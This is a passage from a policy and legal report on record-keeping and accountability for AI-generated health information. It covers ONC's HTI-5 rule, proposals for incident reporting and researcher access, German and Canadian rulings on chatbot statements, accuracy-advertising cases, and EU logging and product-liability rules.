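According to its summary, the final rule is meant to reduce burden, increase flexibility and support innovation. ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that developers will have more time for the needs of hospitals and doctors, and that easier certification will bring more competition and choice. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for changing the AI requirements: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA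 and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, which Pennic explains is the present value of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity. The estimate covers the whole rule and doesn't list the cost of the model cards separately. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for record-software vendors, welcomed several of the changes but was still evaluating the rule when it commented.

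### The objections

The California Attorney General (2026), Rob Bonta, urged ONC in February to keep the requirement. In its proposal, ONC had argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed one. Bonta responded with the results of an inquiry his office began in August 2022. Many California hospitals reported that they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they generally couldn't see how the vendors had built the tools.

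He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. He argued that if some clinicians found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve the cards instead of abolishing them.

Neither side had good evidence about whether people use model cards. The survey shows that people who work on health AI want transparency, but it doesn't show that anyone reads the cards. ONC's argument from the lack of public evidence is also weak, because the requirement had then been in force for less than a year and hospitals have little reason to publish how often their staff open a software label.

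Most commenters opposed the proposal to remove the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the teams that buy and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside. A claim log will likewise be more useful to a safety team than to a doctor with ten minutes per patient. Hospitals can still require the 31 attributes in their contracts and could require a claim log in the same clause, though a small clinic will have less bargaining power than a large hospital group.

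Nonalgorithmic also gives an example of what records of individual decisions can reveal, from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Finding this required a record of each AI decision next to the human one, which a description of the tool could not have provided.

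### What DeVerna and colleagues propose

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* proposes measures mainly for the chatbots that these rules don't cover. It bases them on argument and published research rather than a trial.

**Access for users.** DeVerna and colleagues propose a right of access modeled on patients' existing legal right to see what a clinician wrote about them. It would have revealed what ChatGPT told the bromide patient, but not where the statement came from.

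The proposed incident reports on harmful AI conversations would work like reports of drug side effects, which enter a public record. AI companies would also disclose how their models handle health questions and which conversations their own systems flag.

Drug regulators look for patterns with measures such as the proportional reporting ratio. Applied to assistants, it would be

PRR = (share of reports about one assistant that involve a given harm) / (share of reports about all other assistants that involve it)

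If 30 of 200 reports about one assistant involve a missed drug interaction, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about the others, the ratio of the two proportions is 0.15/0.05, or 3. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean the assistant is three times as dangerous, because nobody knows how many harmful answers went unreported. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that a user whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation.

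If the 30 reports included entries from a claim log, an investigator could see whether the assistant had failed to find the interaction in the drug label or had found it and left it out of its answer.

**Access for researchers.** DeVerna and colleagues want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems in use, in every language those systems serve, because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as a harm, and benchmarks test a model before the public uses it. With a random sample of logged claims, researchers could measure the base rate themselves. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but the platforms have fallen far short of complying.

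**Vetted sources.** DeVerna and colleagues want platforms to treat health questions as a separate category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have approved. Platforms now handle a question about chest pain much like one about restaurant hours. An approved list would keep out planted pages but leave some questions unanswered, and some of the people asking may have no other affordable source of medical advice. Chatbots could also still make unsupported claims while citing approved sources, since the models in the Johns Hopkins study often went beyond the guidelines they quoted.

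### Other laws and proposals

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. The law doesn't require the messages to cite sources, and it doesn't apply to a company that offers a general chatbot directly to the public.

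The UK's Yellow Card scheme collects reports from patients and professionals about side effects of medicines and problems with medical devices, including software. DeVerna and colleagues want something similar, but a scheme for medical products is a poor fit for a chatbot whose maker denies that it is a medical product. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models recommends that governments require independent audits after release when companies deploy such models on a large scale. An auditor could use a claim log, though the recommendation is not specific to claims.

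| Rule or proposal | Status | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| FDA test of independent review | Law, with non-binding guidance | Reviewable sources for a recommendation; no stored record |
| HTI-1 source attributes | End on 28 December 2026 | A description of the tool |
| HTI-1 feedback export | Part of the 2023 rule | A general log of users' responses |
| User access (DeVerna and colleagues) | Proposal | A general log of conversations |
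| Incident reports (DeVerna and colleagues) | Proposal | General logs of harmful or flagged conversations |
| Researcher access (DeVerna and colleagues) | Proposal | Access to systems in use |
| Vetted sources (DeVerna and colleagues) | Proposal | A limit on sources; no record |
| California Assembly Bill 3030 | Law | A disclaimer and a human contact |
| World Health Organization guidance | Recommendation | Independent audits |

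### The case against requiring more

DeVerna and colleagues argue that every major AI company could build the reporting systems now, but they don't estimate the cost. Prices from do Rosario and Atef's comparison of checkers allow a rough estimate for claim-level checks. If an assistant answered a million health questions a day with six claims each, checking every claim would cost about $300 a day with the cheap decision model and about $54,000 a day with GPT-6 Astra. Neither figure includes splitting the answers into claims, finding the sources, storing the log or paying people to review it. A large company could easily afford these checks, but a rule that imposed fixed costs for audits and legal advice would burden a small company more.

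Privacy is a stronger objection. Companies may already use health conversations for training or advertising, sell them, or lose them in a breach. DeVerna and colleagues warn that this could lead to insurance discrimination and identity theft. If lawmakers require chatbot companies to keep claim logs without extending medical privacy rules to them, they could create a large, weakly protected store of health data.

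An incident report containing only the claim, its source, the verdict and the model version would expose much less than a full conversation. But an investigator would also need some of the user's medical details, such as the other drugs they take, to judge whether the advice was dangerous.

ONC's argument about busy clinicians also applies to claim-level records. A doctor who didn't open a tool's model card is unlikely to open six log entries for each answer. Reporting would add more work if clinicians had to find the conversation and fill in the forms themselves.

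Letting a user or doctor report a suspected harm with one click would be better than automatically sending every flag to a regulator. The software would attach the log entries after the user agreed to share them. With ProvenanceGuard's error rates and a 5% base rate, an assistant that makes six million claims a day would generate about two million flags a day, most of them false.

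## What consumer, product and AI law requires

A general chatbot can fall outside almost all health regulation and still be subject to the laws that apply to any business. The company that runs it may be liable for what the chatbot tells people, for how the company advertises the chatbot's accuracy, or for withholding records. None of these laws requires a record of each claim and its source, but such a record could be the deciding evidence in many disputes under them.

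### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It stated that the business was known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". Two publishers sought an injunction, and the Munich Regional Court granted most of it on 28 May 2026.

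According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the overview had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning that concerned another business and didn't mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the companies named in the overview. A checker that compared each claim with the linked pages would have had a good chance of catching this.

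Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that under German law, the operator of a search engine that only lists other people's pages is liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court treated AI Overviews more strictly because it considered them Google's own statements. The overview worded and arranged its answer in its own way and included claims that appeared in none of the search results. Google had also chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence how it worked.

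Earlier rulings had protected search engines because people need them to use the internet and because an operator can't investigate every page it lists. The court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because ordinary links already make the internet usable and Google can at least compare an overview with the pages behind it. The checkers described earlier make that kind of comparison.

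Google replied that users could open the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court held that a company remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which has to be lawful even for people who never open the paper. It added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations of only about 10% of answers, which suggests the court was realistic about readers. Google still repeated after the ruling that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

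The court left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained. They wrote to Google on 2 February, and it replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address. They then used its online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

The ruling also shows why a checker's verdict of "supported" isn't a legal defence. Google had to show that the most damaging factual statements were true, and it cited customer reviews. The court found that anonymous reviews didn't establish this, and that Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked the statements at all. A checker might still have marked some of them "supported" because a review contained them.

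This interim injunction bars Google from repeating the statements in such overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and announced in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The court granted the injunction even though the two overviews no longer appeared, because Google couldn't rule out that its software would generate the same statements again. To comply, Google has to recognize a banned statement in new wording, and a log searchable by meaning would help.

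### Other rulings on what chatbots say

On 24 September 2026, the Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich ruling. Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google refused to act after two notices. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, quotes the court's view that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have found the statements false. The court was optimistic about AI checkers, but judges in Germany will probably ask companies whether they ran such a check after a complaint.

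A Frankfurt court reached a different result in September 2025. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges considered liability for false overviews possible, but found the one about penis enlargement surgery "ultimately not false" when read in full. A claim log should therefore keep the whole answer, since a claim that looks false on its own may be accurate in context.

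In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a cosmetic clinic liable for a chatbot that falsely called the clinic's two managing doctors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic unsuccessfully argued that its developer had given the chatbot only the clinic's own texts, none of which contained the false titles. After the complaint, the clinic had quickly added an instruction and a word filter to stop the error, and the court took this as evidence that it could have done so before launch. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

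The best-known earlier case is from Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline didn't allow, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice* notes that the chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

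Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong, that it had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

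McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) points out that the airline gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot. The airline might have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the system. A claim log could supply part of that defence if it showed that the company checked answers and corrected the errors it found.

In the Canadian and Munich cases, the people suing supplied the evidence of what the AI wrote. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that Moffatt had a screenshot. The publishers had emails with copies of the overviews, because Google wouldn't confirm that the overviews had appeared. LG Berlin II (2026), another ruling on Google's AI answers, notes that Google generates a new one for every query, so nobody can reliably reproduce an earlier answer. Pfitzer advises people to save a screenshot with the search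 term, date and time.

A patient injured by the claim about three days of ibuprofen couldn't rely on these rulings alone. The German cases concerned reputations and misleading advertising, and the courts ordered companies to stop making the statements at issue. The patient would want compensation and would have to prove that the advice caused the injury. The Air Canada case is closer, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts.

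### Advertised accuracy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A company that advertises a measurable result must have a reasonable basis for it before running the advertisement. States have similar laws.

In September 2024, Texas applied its law to Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or under one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a penalty. For five years, it must either define any such figure it advertises and explain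 the calculation, or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or should know about.

A rate that low is very hard to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would need to check about 300,000 independent cases to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At 15 seconds per case, that would take one person 1,250 hours. The company also has a lot of freedom in how it defines "severe", since changing only the reviewers' instructions can change an error rate several-fold, as it did in Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes.

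The natural evidence for a figure like this would be a random sample of logged claims with human labels, though the settlement doesn't require Pieces to log individual claims. The FTC's 2025 order against Workado comes closer to a duty to keep records, because it requires the company to keep the evidence behind any claims it makes about how well its products work. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text.

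These rules apply only to what a company chooses to advertise. A company that publishes no accuracy figure and promises nothing about reliability has little reason under these rules to measure its error rate.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has explicit rules on logs, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.
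- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** gives organizations that use the system the same minimum for logs under their control. They must also monitor the system and report risks.

None of the three mentions claims or sources. Article 12 gives detailed requirements for a log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. For other systems, the provider must decide which events matter. An unsupported claim about a drug dose could be one of them, since it may reveal a risk to health. But a provider could probably also comply by logging conversations, errors and software versions.

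Six months is also a short time for medical injuries. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may still be able to read how the developers designed the checker long after the provider has deleted the checker's verdict on the answer a patient received.

A system is high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement or emergency triage. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, including the law on medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a question about ibuprofen usually fits neither description, because its maker doesn't sell it for a listed purpose or as a medical device. The same model sold as a tool for adjusting patients' medication would probably be high-risk.

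The duties for general chatbots are lighter. For example, a chatbot must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI. Developers must document the underlying models but don't have to log each answer. The Act also doesn't give injured users a right to compensation. The Munich court didn't apply the Act to the publishers' case because the Act offers only a complaint to a regulator, in addition to existing remedies.

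The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A medical assistant that counts as a regulated product therefore has no logging duty under the Act until August 2028.

### Two standards for logs

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies can comply with the Act without following a standard. But if the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

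ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and national standards bodies received a full draft to vote on in 2025. It covers what a logging system should be able to do and how to structure the information. prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both are meant for AI systems of every kind, from cameras to hiring software, so they are unlikely to define fields such as "stated source" or "closest passage".

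A common event format would still make it easier for a hospital to combine its own log with the provider's. Developers can build the claim log now and map its fields to the standard later.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The revised EU Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, and therefore AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

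Its rules on evidence matter most for a claim log. Suppose the patient who took ibuprofen sues the company behind the assistant, and has a copy of the conversation and the hospital's diagnosis of a kidney injury. If these documents make the case plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This could include the retrieved documents, the checker's score of 0.08 and the record of the seven-second delay before the warning appeared. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can understand.

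Normally the patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The court must presume a defect in three situations:

1. The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
3. An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the injury.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

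The Directive doesn't require anyone to create a claim log, and a company can't disclose a record it never made. But without a log, the patient could argue more easily that proof is excessively difficult, and the company would have less evidence to rebut a presumption. Patients generally have three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. Their rights expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If the company deletes its log after six months, the log will often be gone by the time a patient sues.

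It is unclear whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided the case of a woman who had a toxic reaction after following a health tip in an Austrian newspaper. The tip was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, but the columnist meant minutes. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the paper itself. The new Directive's preamble also states that information isn't a product.

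An AI company could argue that its chatbot's answer is information, like the horseradish tip. The patient would reply that the software is the product, and that it is defective if it gives a made-up safe duration for a drug. The patient's argument seems stronger, because the company designed the software to generate answers and could have made it withhold unsupported ones. But a court could still side with the company, and the Directive would then not cover much of the harm from chatbots.

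### California's law and two US proposals

California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the AI caused it and whether others were partly at fault. A claim log contains evidence on all three questions, but the law doesn't require one.

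New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make companies liable if their chatbots give substantive advice that a person would need a licence to give, in fields such as medicine and law. Users could sue for their losses, and a notice that they are talking to a machine wouldn't protect the company. A Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026. If it isn't enacted by the end of 2026, when the two-year session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

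S7263 does not require companies to log claims or cite sources, and better sources might not help them comply. If advising a particular patient to combine ibuprofen and lisinopril counts as practising medicine, the chatbot would break the rule even if a drug label supported the advice. The bill could therefore lead companies to block personal health questions instead of checking the answers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, offers legislators a model chatbot bill. They can change any part of it, and it has no legal force until a legislature passes a version of it.

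### Would a log of ignored flags help or hurt?

A company can ignore a flag by not showing it to the user or by not correcting the claim. A user can also see a flag and follow the advice anyway. These cases have different legal effects. No court has yet ruled on a claim log, so the table gives the likely effects.

| Law | The company ignored the flag | The user saw the flag and went ahead |
|---|---|---|
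| German rulings on AI search | Liability doesn't depend on fault, but the flag proves that checking was possible | Uncertain, though the Munich court noted that the overview carried no warning |
| Negligence, as in the Air Canada case | Strong evidence of carelessness | Helps the company, because relying on the claim was less reasonable |
| US rules on advertised accuracy | Hurts if reviewed flags contradict the advertised rate | Little effect |
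| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | May show that the company should have reported a risk | Little effect |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Helps the patient prove a defect | May reduce the compensation |
| New York's S7263, if enacted | Proves that the chatbot gave the advice | Probably little effect |

A company that chose not to run a checker, to reduce its legal risk, would have less damaging evidence on file, but the user would still have the screenshot. The company would be in Air Canada's position, with nothing to show that it had taken care. Deleting a log after a dispute begins is worse. In US federal courts, if a company destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

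The number of ignored flags can also mislead a court, because most flags can be false alarms when unsupported claims are rare. A lawyer could still tell a jury that the company ignored hundreds of thousands of warnings. To answer this, the company would need a written rule, adopted before the injury, on which flags it shows or reviews, and human labels for a random sample of the rest. The company would find it much harder to explain why it ignored a low score on a claim about how long a patient can safely take a drug.
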